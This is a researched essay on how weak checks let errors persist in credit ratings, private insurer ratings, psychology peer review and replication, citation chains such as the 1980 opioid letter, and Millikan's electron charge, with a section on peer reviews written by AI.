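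Dodd-Frank also required federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules and find other measures of risk. State insurance regulators had already stopped relying on ratings for mortgage securities. In 2009 they hired PIMCO, an asset manager, to estimate the losses instead. But insurers' capital requirements for most other bonds still depend on ratings.

The issuer-pays system, in which sellers of securities pay the agencies that rate them, remained in place. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken, a senator from Minnesota, that would have had a board choose which agency gave each new structured security its initial rating. Sellers would still have paid, but they could no longer have shopped around for a lenient agency. Negotiators from the House and Senate replaced the plan with a study. The SEC delivered the study in 2012, held a public discussion in 2013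 and did not adopt the plan.

Assigned raters would have resembled the randomly assigned auditors in the Gujarat trial, but with no equivalent of the college that repeated the auditors' readings. The Senate subcommittee also proposed that the SEC rank agencies by accuracy (Insurance Journal, 2011), but in years with few defaults, a reckless agency looks as accurate as a careful one.

S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle lawsuits by the Justice Department and a group of states over its mortgage ratings. Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay about $864 million to settle similar claims.

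### Private ratings and life insurers

Insurers' capital rules have since created demand for private ratings, which an agency discloses only to a bond's seller, its investors and their regulators. Life insurers use these ratings for private credit, meaning loans and bonds that rarely trade publicly. A higher rating lets an insurer hold less capital against a bond while still earning its high interest, so the seller and the buyer both gain from a generous rating, whoever pays the agency. The policyholders who may depend on the bond decades later have no say in the rating.

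The use of private ratings for insurers' debt has risen tenfold since 2018, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Insurance companies use rate shopping to boost returns from private credit* (2026), a partisan source. *US annuity boom fuels private credit surge that worries regulators* (Rosanes, 2026) puts holdings of private illiquid bonds at $807 billion in 2025. By August 2026, nearly half of the life insurance industry's bonds were privately placed, meaning that issuers sold them directly to selected investors (Rosanes, *Private credit now dominates life insurer bonds as NAIC rewrites the rulebook*, 2026). Many of these are conventional corporate bonds, so the share is a better measure of how much of the market is out of public view than of how much of it is risky.

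The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (June 2026) described research that found that the ratings behind a growing part of the $1.8 trillion private-credit market systematically understated risk.

Layering has returned too. *Buyout firms are slicing their debt to try to get cautious insurance dollars* (Sellers, 2026) describes how private equity funds short of cash divide their debt into layers to attract cautious insurers. Another popular vehicle, the rated note feeder, raises money for a private credit fund partly by selling rated notes. An insurer can need less capital to hold these notes than to invest in the fund directly, although the underlying loans are the same. Moody's warned that the credit risk of these vehicles was untested, according to *Life insurers' fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny* (Rosanes, 2026). Moody's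 has a commercial interest in such warnings because it competes with the smaller agencies that issue many private ratings, but it is right that these vehicles have little history in a severe downturn.

Mistakes in private ratings may take longer to discover than mistakes in mortgage ratings did. Traders could watch an index tied to subprime bonds fall, and anyone could look up the bonds' ratings. Most private loans have no market price, and a lender can postpone a default by giving the borrower more time. Private ratings also aren't public, so outsiders can't compare them.

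State regulators can see these ratings. Since January 2026, analysts at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the states coordinate insurance regulation, have been able to challenge a rating that differs from their own assessment by at least three notches, roughly the distance from A to BBB. *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, September 2026) reports on further checks of ratings and valuations. Insurers don't choose these analysts, so the conflict of interest is much weaker. But the analysts, like the agencies, have to estimate how private loans would fare in a deep recession, and they have just as little experience of one to draw on.

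## Peer review and the replication failures in psychology

Psychologists can usually check a finding by running the experiment again, but before the 2010s they seldom did. They relied instead on peer review, in which other researchers judge a manuscript before a journal publishes it. When a large group of psychologists repeated 100 published studies, they failed to reproduce most of the original findings.

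### What reviewers see

An author sends a manuscript to a journal. The editor, usually a researcher in the same field, rejects many submissions straight away and sends the others to two or three reviewers. The reviewers report the manuscript's faults and recommend accepting it, rejecting it or asking for changes, but the editor makes the decision. Reviewers normally stay anonymous.

Reviewers judge the author's account of the work. They don't watch or repeat the experiment, and in psychology they rarely received the data. If an author ran five experiments and wrote up only the two that worked, reviewers might not be able to tell from the manuscript that the other three existed. PCAOB inspectors can at least demand an auditor's whole file.

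Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the work of peer review, nearly always without pay, according to Verma (2026) in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* Journals know little about how well they review. In *Peer review: tips from field experts for junior reviewers*, Alam and Patel (2015) said their medical journal picked reviewers for their reputation and expertise, and admitted that nobody had tested whether such people review well. *Peer Review: Publication's Gold Standard* cites a study in which no type of formal training or experience predicted the quality of a reviewer's work.

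Authors don't pay their reviewers and usually don't choose them, so the conflict of interest is weaker than at a rating agency, although a reviewer may be a friend or a rival. But reviewers learned their methods from the same teachers and textbooks as the authors, so peer review falls short of an outside check. Reviewers also help select their successors, because a researcher who publishes in a journal becomes a likely reviewer for it, and a long list of publications leads to a post with the power to hire others.

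### An experiment with planted errors

In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues at the BMJ, a medical journal, published an experiment on how many errors reviewers catch. They inserted nine major errors and five minor ones into three reports of medical trials that had already passed review. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that 607 reviewers took part. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay critical of peer review, between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, and on average they found 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors.

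A reviewer who finds 2.7 of nine errors misses 70% of them. Two such reviewers would both miss 49% if their misses were independent, or 54% if their misses had a correlation of 0.25. Three independent reviewers would still all miss 34%. An editor needs only one fatal flaw to reject a paper, so reviewers may be better at stopping bad papers than at listing what is wrong with them. But all these errors were visible on the page, and reviewers presumably do much worse with faults that the author doesn't report.

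*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of reviewer training, with 616 participants, and found no effect on the quality of their reports, though the estimate was imprecise. In the one trial that recorded time, reviewers spent a little under two hours on a manuscript with or without training.

### A paper on precognition

In 2011 the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, a leading journal in the field, published a paper by Daryl Bem of Cornell University that reported evidence of precognition. Bem had run nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. In one, students guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid a picture, and a computer then picked the position at random. They located erotic pictures 53.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In another, students took a memory test and recalled more of the words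 they would practise afterwards than of the words they would not. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results, which by convention means that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong less than 5% of the time.

Four reviewers had examined the paper. Charles Judd, an editor of the journal, told the *New York Times* that it met the usual standards even though no known mechanism could explain the results. Readers therefore had to conclude either that people can sense the future or that papers with false findings could meet the usual standards.

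Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn gave good grounds for the second conclusion in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). They simulated researchers studying an effect that doesn't exist, who should get a significant result 5% of the time. The rate rose to between 8% and 13% if the researchers took one common liberty, such as measuring two outcomes and reporting whichever was significant, or adding participants when the first result wasn't. It reached 61% when they combined four such liberties. None of the liberties involves inventing data, and a reviewer who reads only about the successful analysis can't tell that the researchers tried others.

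Many reviewers would not have objected anyway, because they worked the same way. In a 2012 survey of about 2,000 psychologists by Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, roughly two-thirds admitted not reporting all of a study's measures. More than half had checked whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. Researchers and reviewers alike failed to see the problem with these habits, which also made papers easier to publish because journals preferred significant results.

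*The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) argued that such habits can spread without anybody cheating or slacking. If careers depend on publications, researchers whose methods produce more of them will be more successful and will pass those methods on to their students. The paper also found that the statistical power of behavioural studies, meaning their chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, had not improved in 60 years despite repeated warnings that it was too low.

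The psychologists Stuart Ritchie, Richard Wiseman and Christopher French repeated the last experiment in Bem's precognition paper three times and found no effect. The journal that had published Bem's paper rejected their manuscript without review because it did not publish replications. Two more journals declined it. A fourth sent it to two reviewers, and one liked it but the other, Bem, did not. A fifth journal, *PLoS ONE*, published it in 2012.

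The original journal did print seven failed replications by another team later that year. In 2023 a group of laboratories reported on a version of the curtain experiment that sceptics and believers in psychic phenomena had designed together. The more than 2,000 participants guessed correctly 49.9% of the time.

### One hundred repeats

The Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers organised by the psychologist Brian Nosek, published the first broad test in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015). Its members repeated 100 studies from three leading psychology journals, nearly all from 2008. They used the original materials when they could get them and asked the original authors to comment on their plans. They chose samples large enough that about 89 of the repeats should have given significant results if the original findings were all real and accurately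 measured, but only 35 did.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Original studies with significant results | 97% |
| Repeats with significant results | 36% |
| Original effects within the repeat's 95% confidence interval | 47% |
| Repeats that the team judged to have reproduced the original result | 39% |
| Effects that were significant when original and repeat were combined | 68% |

On average, the effects in the replications were half as large as in the original studies. The 68% figure holds only if the original results were unbiased, which is hard to accept when 97% of them were positive. The 36% figure does not mean that the other findings were false, because a replication can miss a real effect by chance.

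Daniel Gilbert, Gary King and two colleagues objected in *Science* in 2016 that many replications had not been faithful to the original studies. In one case, the original researchers had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, and the replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. The critics also found that replications succeeded about 60% of the time when the original authors had endorsed the replication plan, and 15% of the time when they had not. The replicators answered that authors who doubted their own findings might have been less willing to endorse a plan.

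*Many Labs 5* (2020) later tested the objection. Charles Ebersole and colleagues took ten of the replications that had worried the original authors, revised the procedures with expert reviewers, and ran both the old and new versions in several laboratories, typically with more than 1,000 participants per study. The median correlation was 0.05 with the new procedures and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. Poor copying of the original methods may explain individual failures, but evidently not most of them.

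### Larger tests in 2025 and 2026

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. Overall, 49% of the papers replicated, as did 49% of the 58 psychology papers, by the usual standard of a significant result in the original direction. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

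Thirteen definitions of success gave rates from 29% to 75%, so the 49% figure depends a good deal on the definition. The 2015 project, which found 36%, sampled different journals and fields, so the higher figure can't be read as an improvement. Tyner and colleagues found no significant trend by year of publication. Other fields have similar trouble. In 2025 a coalition of Brazilian laboratories reported on repeats of 47 biomedical experiments, of which between 15% and 45% replicated, depending on the criterion.

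The 2026 project also asked researchers to predict which claims would replicate. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that their predictions were right 76% and 78% of the time, using the best measure for each of two methods. Giving the same answer every time would have been right about half the time. The forecasters had seen a decade of publicity about failed replications, so reviewers in 2010 might have done worse. Still, a shared blind spot can't be the whole explanation if insiders can often spot a weak finding when asked. Editors more often asked reviewers whether a finding was new and important than whether it would replicate.

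### When a false view can persist

The economists Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, worked out when a field might never correct an error. In their model, scientists hold either a better view or a worse one, and nobody knows which is which. Tenured scientists train students, who adopt their teacher's view and keep it for life. A randomly chosen tenured scientist then decides whether each student gets tenure. Those who get it train and judge the next generation. The model has four variables:

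- σ is the share of tenured scientists who hold the better view.
- α is the chance that an unbiased evaluator rejects a candidate who holds the better view.
- β is the chance that an unbiased evaluator accepts a candidate who holds the worse view. The chance of rejecting that candidate, 1 − β, is the field's power.
- ε is the strength of evaluators' bias towards candidates who agree with them.

An unbiased evaluator rejects better-view candidates with probability α and accepts worse-view candidates with probability β. Candidates with the better view tend to do better research, so the evaluator rejects them less often, and α is smaller than 1 − β. Bias, measured by ε, lowers the two probabilities to (1 − ε)α and (1 − ε)β if the evaluator holds the better view, and raises them to (1 + ε)α and (1 + ε)β if the evaluator holds the worse view.

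Without bias, the better view always wins eventually, however low the power. With bias, the worse view takes over if two conditions hold. Power must be low, meaning that

1 − β < α + ε/(1 + ε),

and the better view must start with a share of tenured scientists below the threshold

σ* = ½ [1 − (1 − α − β) / (ε(α + β))].

Suppose unbiased evaluators would reject 40% of candidates with the better view and 50% of those with the worse view, and the bias is 0.2. Then α is 0.4, and β and power are both 0.5. The power is below 0.4 + 0.2/1.2, or about 0.57, so the first condition holds. The threshold σ* is about 22%.

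| Chance of tenure | Evaluator holds the better view | Evaluator holds the worse view |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate holds the better view | 68% | 52% |
| Candidate holds the worse view | 40% | 60% |

If 10% of the tenured scientists who evaluate candidates hold the better view, a candidate who shares it has a 53.6% chance of tenure (0.1 × 68% + 0.9 × 52%), while a candidate with the worse view has a 58% chance. The better view becomes less common even though its supporters do better research and are no more biased than their opponents. If 30% had held it at the start, its candidates would have had the advantage, 56.8% to 54%, and it would eventually have prevailed.

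The better view declines slowly. If each scientist trained the same number of students and then retired, its share would fall from 10% to 9.3% in one academic generation and take about eight generations to halve. An observer would see a small minority that never seemed to grow. But with the better view at 10%, a modest increase in the power of tests, from 50% to just over 54%, would give its candidates the advantage and reverse the decline.

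Nobody has measured these quantities for a real field, but there is evidence for the bias. In 1977 the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 reviewers versions of a manuscript that described the same procedure but reported different results. Reviewers rated the method more highly when the results agreed with their own views.

Akerlof and Michaillat also give historical cases. Few astronomers accepted that the earth moves around the sun until better observations, above all with telescopes after 1609, made the older theory hard to defend. Breast cancer surgeons had evidence but did not use it to judge one another. George Crile published figures in 1961 suggesting that removing the whole breast and the chest muscles saved no more lives than smaller operations. Trainees still became surgeons by showing that they could perform the larger operation, and in 1968 it made up 86% of surgical treatments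 for breast cancer. A randomised trial confirmed Crile's finding in 1981. These cases fit the model, but Akerlof and Michaillat chose them, and none involves a field that corrected itself without better tests.

The model's weakest assumption is that tenured scientists never change their minds. Psychology is a counterexample. Better tests set off the change there, as the model predicts, but journals tightened their rules within about a decade, much faster than one generation of professors could replace another.

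The paper's own review was a small case of insider certification. Akerlof belonged to the academy that publishes the journal, and members could at that time choose the reviewers of their own papers. One of the two reviewers was Joshua Graff Zivin. The paper cites, as possible evidence of the bias, his research on what happens to a field after a leading scientist dies.

### After a leading scientist dies

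That research later appeared as Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* It covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. It divides their work into 3,076 narrow subfields and compares these with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists had not died.

After a scientist died, papers by their former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Most of the newcomers had not worked in the subfield before. Their additional papers were disproportionately influential, with output rising by about 38% in the most-cited 1% and not rising in the least-cited quarter.

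This supports the idea that established scientists affect who works on a subject, but mostly not through the mechanism in the model. Only three of the 452 had recently sat on the government panels that award grants, and only three had edited journals, so few could have turned outsiders away. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous figure. Surviving allies may also have kept some outsiders away. Fewer outsiders arrived where the dead scientist's collaborators sat on grant panels, though that comparison is imprecise.

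The study offers little evidence that false views had persisted. The newcomers applied more recent ideas to the same central questions, and they did not necessarily overturn what the field believed. Their total output did not rise, because they wrote less on other subjects. They also came from other fields, which cannot happen in Akerlof and Michaillat's model, where every new scientist is the student of an insider. Real sciences therefore have a way of correcting errors that the model leaves out. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier studies found little support for the belief that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas.

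### The checks that worked

Repeating experiments exposed the problem because the new data did not depend on the judgement of the original authors or their reviewers. But repeating a study is slow and expensive, and it can't detect an error that both studies share. Tyner and colleagues warn that an original study and its repeat may both use a faulty measure and so produce the same wrong answer.

Sharing data takes less work and allows a different check, rerunning the original analysis. In the 2026 project, researchers could obtain the data for only 24% of 600 papers. They tried to reproduce the results of 143 papers and at least roughly succeeded with 74%. The rate was 91% when the authors had shared both data and computer code, and 38% when the researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Careful authors may be more willing to share, so the difference does not prove that sharing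 makes papers more accurate.

Shared data can also expose fraud. In 2020, "Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty" reported a failure to replicate a well-known 2012 paper on honesty by most of the same researchers, who also posted the original data. Simmons, Nelson, Simonsohn and several anonymous researchers examined the car mileages that customers had supposedly reported to an insurer. Mileages between zero and 50,000 were about equally common, with almost none above that, which real driving would not produce. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021. Its original reviewers had no comparable chance to notice the pattern.

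A more radical reform, the registered report, has reviewers judge the question and the method before the researcher collects any data. If they approve, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the result. The neuroscientist Chris Chambers introduced the format at the journal *Cortex* in 2013.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), by Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis reported was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Part of the difference may come from what researchers chose to study, because more than half of the registered reports were replications, and researchers may prefer the format for ideas they doubt. But even among registered reports of new research, the rate was only about 50%.

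A 96% rate of positive results is implausible. Even if every hypothesis that psychologists tested were true, their studies would need 96% power to produce that rate. If half were true, and studies had 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, the expected rate would be 42.5%, close to what the registered reports found. The reviewers of both kinds of paper come from the same profession and have the same training, but those who review registered reports can't favour positive results because the results don't exist yet, and authors gain nothing by searching for them.

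Most of the reformers were insiders too. Nosek, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn all held university posts and published in the journals they criticised. They knew from experience which shortcuts their colleagues took, and an outsider would have struggled to learn this from published papers. But their colleagues could look at the new data, so they did not have to trust the reformers' judgement.

Reformers need checking as well. In 2023 Nosek, Nelson and other researchers published a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* reporting that findings produced with rigorous methods replicated at a high rate. They wrote that they had registered their analyses in advance, but critics found that this was not true of the central one, and the journal retracted the paper in 2024. The researchers accepted that the statement was wrong but disputed other criticisms. Reviewers had missed the error, which the critics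 caught by comparing the paper with the public registrations.

### Reviews written by AI

Reviewers have recently begun to delegate their work to AI models, most visibly at AI conferences. Verma reports that AAAI, a large conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 members.

*Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) cites an estimate that ChatGPT had substantially modified 10.6% of the sentences in reviews for ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. The researchers who made that estimate found no significant sign of ChatGPT in reviews for the Nature group's journals. For ICLR 2026, Pangram, which sells AI-text detection software, classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as entirely AI-written and found some AI involvement in more than half. The 2024 figure is a share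 of sentences and the 2026 figures are shares of reviews, so they don't give a growth rate. Pangram has a commercial interest in finding AI text, but its software did not label any human-written review from 2022 as entirely AI-written.

ICLR (2025) allowed reviewers to use AI assistance but required them to disclose it and held them responsible for what the model wrote.

AI reviews may be better than the human reviews they replace. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared them with reviews written by well-paid experts and judged unusually good by editors and authors. The AI reviews did better on every measure they could construct. (King was also one of the critics of the 2015 replication project.) *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that both an AI judge and former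 journal editors preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of blind comparisons. King and Worthington mention two other recent comparisons, with conflicting results. Human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT about 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, while two editors of a cardiology journal rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

Editors can prefer a review that misses the same faults as every other review. Two human reviewers bring at least somewhat different experience to a paper, but if both paste it into the same model, the editor may get the same opinion twice. The risk is greater if an AI model also wrote the paper, which *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) describes as a feedback loop. AAAI avoided part of this problem in 2026 by adding one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977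 papers. An experiment like Schroter's, with planted errors and several AI models as reviewers, could measure how many faults the models miss and how often they miss the same ones.

An AI reviewer could also rerun a paper's whole analysis before the editor decides, which few human reviewers have time to do. It would need the data, but three-quarters of the papers in the 2026 project had none available.

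## Citation chains that turned weak evidence into accepted fact

A scientist who cites a paper in support of a claim vouches for the claim without testing it again. Science could hardly work otherwise, because a biomedical article has about 50 references, and neither its authors nor its reviewers could repeat the research behind each one. But a claim that appears in a hundred papers looks better supported than a claim in one, even if it came from the same source in all hundred. The repetition adds evidence only if scientists reached the claim independently.

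### How careful people can agree on a wrong answer

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how a group of people who all reason well can still settle on a wrong answer. In an information cascade, people rationally copy earlier choices and stop using their own evidence. In one of the paper's examples, a referee learns that two other journals have rejected a manuscript. Each earlier referee could have been wrong, but the two rejections may still outweigh the third referee's own good impression.

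Suppose people choose one after another between two answers, A and B. Each person has a private piece of evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and can see what earlier people chose but not why. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own private evidence.

The first person follows their own evidence, so the second can infer it from that choice. If the second person's evidence points the other way, the two pieces cancel out, and under the rule for ties the second person also follows their own. The first two choices therefore reveal both people's evidence. If both chose A, the third person should choose A even if their own evidence points to B, because it is outweighed two to one. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from the third's choice and is in the same position as the third, as is everyone who follows.

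The first two people are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. Otherwise they disagree, their evidence cancels out, and the third person starts afresh. The chance that the group ends up copying the wrong answer is therefore

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 16%,

however many people follow. The copying also starts early. By the time ten people have chosen, the chance that a cascade has begun is almost 99%.

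The chance of a wrong cascade depends a good deal on how people break ties. In the 1992 paper, people with balanced evidence toss a coin, so the second person sometimes copies the first against their own evidence, and the third can't tell when this has happened. The chance of a wrong cascade then rises to about 25%, not much better than the 30% error rate of one person judging alone.

The group would do much better if everyone wrote down their evidence before seeing anyone else's choice and the majority then decided. Five people would be wrong 16% of the time, 11 people 8% and 25 people less than 2%. Ten thousand people in a cascade share almost none of their evidence, so they are only about as reliable as five who judge separately.

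The Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, had a partial remedy. According to the Talmud, its judges voted in reverse order of seniority, so the junior judges could not simply follow the senior ones. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of later research, mentions this custom and stresses that cascades are fragile, because everyone in one can work out that it rests on little evidence. If somebody publishes one new piece of contrary evidence, no better than what each person already has, the next person whose own evidence also disagrees will stop copying.

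Publishing evidence alongside conclusions should help a scientific literature resist cascades, but only if later authors read the original papers and report what they find there.

### A protein in a muscle disease

*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) mapped the citations behind one belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. The belief was that patients' muscle fibres produce β-amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibres. At least 200 journal articles had described this as likely or established. Greenberg collected every statement on the subject in English-language papers listed in PubMed, the main index of medical research, up to October 2007. The network contained 242 papers and 675 citations.

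Greenberg compared the treatment of ten papers that reported data on whether the fibres contained abnormal amounts of the protein or its precursors. Four supported the belief. All four came from one laboratory, two of them probably reported mostly the same data, and none gave a proper count of affected fibres. The other six weakened or contradicted the belief. Three came from independent laboratories, which examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Two more came from the same laboratory as the supportive four and reported that the precursors also appeared in regenerating muscle in patients with other diseases.

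The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, and the six contrary ones received the rest. Authors left out the contrary data, and nobody published a rebuttal of it. The laboratory that had published on both sides never cited one of its own contrary papers, though it cited other papers with data on β-amyloid 104 times.

Such omissions can be accidental. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher who studies children's language problems recalls regularly citing in talks three twin studies that found a strong genetic influence. A fourth study had found something very different. The researcher had worked with the people who ran it and knew its results well, but failed to mention it for a year or two, and noticed the omission only when writing a review of the subject.

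Greenberg also found authors changing what a paper had reported. Three later papers cited one of the contrary papers as confirming the belief, although it had found no precursor protein and no β-amyloid in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two.

Citation alone turned a related hypothesis, that β-amyloid builds up before anything else goes wrong in the muscle, into accepted fact. One of the four supportive papers suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes". A later paper cited it for the unqualified statement that the deposits come before the other damage. Of the 37 citations for claims of this kind, nine were to papers that contained nothing about the order of events.

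Review articles spread the belief to people who had not seen the data, and no review mentioned the contrary data. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of citations leading from one paper to the next, and found that 95% of them ran through four reviews by one research group. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations increased sevenfold to 636, and supportive paths increased 777-fold to about 220,000. The second figure exaggerates how much the belief grew, because paths multiply. If ten papers cite a review that cites four others, those 14 citations make 40 two-step paths. But it does show how many paths ran through a few articles.

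The belief also helped researchers win funding. Greenberg requested 27 successful grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health and received nine. Eight of these contained similar distortions, and some used them to justify the proposed research.

Greenberg did not test whether the belief was true. He classified most of the statements alone, although a colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all those with data. Some of the statements could be read differently, but the imbalance in citations is too large to depend on a few doubtful cases.

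Greenberg thought the belief was possibly an information cascade. As in the model, many authors probably trusted their colleagues and never learned of the contrary evidence. But in the model, one new piece of public evidence can end a cascade, whereas this belief persisted even though six contrary papers had been in print for about 12 years. Scientists also had reasons to join in that the model leaves out, since journals prefer positive results and funders want a strong hypothesis based on the existing literature.

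Greenberg exposed the citation chain by tracing its claims back to the original data, which took an expert willing to read hundreds of papers. Exposing a chain doesn't necessarily end the belief, and Greenberg warned that claims in medicine can persist after they have been contradicted.

### Five sentences about hospital patients

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a five-sentence letter by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. Among those with no history of addiction, they found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction, one of them major. They concluded that addiction was rare in medical patients with no such history.

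Porter and Jick did not explain how the hospitals had looked for addiction. They also reported nothing about what happened after patients went home, or about people who take opioids for months or years to treat chronic pain. Their conclusion may well have been right for the patients they described.

*A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (Leung, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017) identified 608 articles that had cited the letter by March 2017. Two reviewers independently judged how each article had portrayed it.

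| Articles citing the 1980 letter | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 608 | 100% |
| Cited it as evidence that addiction was rare | 439 | 72% |
| Did not mention that the patients were in hospital | 491 | 81% |

Eleven other letters that the journal printed around the same time had a median of 11 citations. Citations of Porter and Jick's letter increased noticeably after 1995, when OxyContin, a long-acting form of the opioid oxycodone, came on the market. *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics*, an encyclopedia article named after the letter, reports that *Scientific American* called the letter an "extensive study" in 1990 and that *Time* called it a "landmark study" in 2001.

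The letter takes less than a minute to read, yet authors still got it wrong, including some who recognised the harm. *The opioid epidemic*, a review of how the drugs act on the brain, lists the letter among the causes of doctors' overconfidence. But it says the four patients became addicted "after leaving the hospital", which Porter and Jick never wrote.

Leung and colleagues believed that these citations contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears about addiction. More than 183,000 Americans died of overdoses involving prescription opioids between 1999 and 2015. David Juurlink, who led the analysis, told CBS News that the letter was the key piece of literature that helped manufacturers win over front-line doctors. But Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, thought it unlikely that the letter alone had a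 profound effect on patient care and treated it as an example of the influence of drug companies and others.

The cautious view is easier to defend, because citation counts can't show why a doctor wrote a prescription. Doctors also heard other weak claims that encouraged prescribing. One was "pseudoaddiction", the idea that patients who seem addicted may simply need more pain relief. Researchers coined the term in 1989. Greene and Chambers (2015), in *Pseudoaddiction*, found that 224 articles had discussed it by 2014 but none had tested it empirically.

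Events outside the literature probably did most to stop authors from citing the letter uncritically. Leung and colleagues noted that authors had already become much less likely to cite it approvingly by 2017, so their own count can't have caused the change. OxyContin's manufacturer and three of its executives had pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction, and by 2017 millions of Americans were addicted to opioids. That year, 37 years after printing the letter, the *New England Journal of Medicine* added a warning that authors had "heavily and uncritically cited" it. Jick came to regret the letter's part in the crisis, according to WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers*.

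### The charge of the electron

Physicists once relied on a slightly wrong value for the electron's charge. The American physicist Robert Millikan had measured how charged drops of oil moved through air between two metal plates. To calculate the charge, he needed the viscosity of air, or its resistance to flow. NIST's *Introduction to the constants for nonexperts* explains that Millikan took this figure almost entirely from a measurement by a student, who had made a subtle error. The calculated charge varies with viscosity to the power of 1.5, so a viscosity about 0.4% too low makes the charge about 0.6% too low. Other laboratories could have repeated the experiment indefinitely, timing their drops perfectly, and still confirmed the wrong charge if they used the same figure for viscosity.

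In 1917 Millikan reported a value of 4.774 ± 0.002 for the electron's charge, in the units of the time. By the 1930s physicists had an indirect method that used neither oil nor air. They measured the charge needed to deposit one mole of a metal such as silver from a solution, then divided it by the number of atoms in a mole, which they calculated from X-ray measurements of the spacing between atoms in a crystal. The result was 4.8021 ± 0.0009, which differed from Millikan's value by 14 times his stated margin of error. The two methods agreed once physicists recalculated Millikan's results with a corrected value for the viscosity of air.

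In a popular story about this episode, the physicist Richard Feynman said that each new measurement after Millikan's was a little higher than the last, because physicists looked harder for mistakes when their results were far from Millikan's than when they were close. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) compared the story with published values. The table gives some of these values in modern units.

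| Year | Physicist | Method | Charge (10⁻¹⁹ coulombs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | Millikan | Oil drops | 1.592 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-rays | 1.592 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.599 |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.603 |
| 1935 | Söderman | X-rays | 1.603 |
| 1936 | Kellström | Oil drops | 1.607 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drops | 1.585 |
| 1939 | Dunnington | X-rays | 1.602 |
| Today | | | 1.602 |

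The values jump within about three years as physicists develop the X-ray method, rather than creeping upwards over the decades as Feynman described. By 1931 they are slightly above the modern value, and the two oil-drop results from 1936 are on either side of it. Wadlund's result came from a new method but equalled Millikan's, as one would expect if Feynman was right about how physicists treated surprising results. But this is only one case and may be a coincidence. SciPython listed only the papers it could obtain, and published values don't show which results physicists discarded.

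### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a paper, it announces that readers should no longer rely on the paper, but authors often continue to cite it. In 2021 Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider published a study of 13,252 passages in which biomedical articles cited a paper after its retraction. Only 5.4% of the passages acknowledged the retraction.

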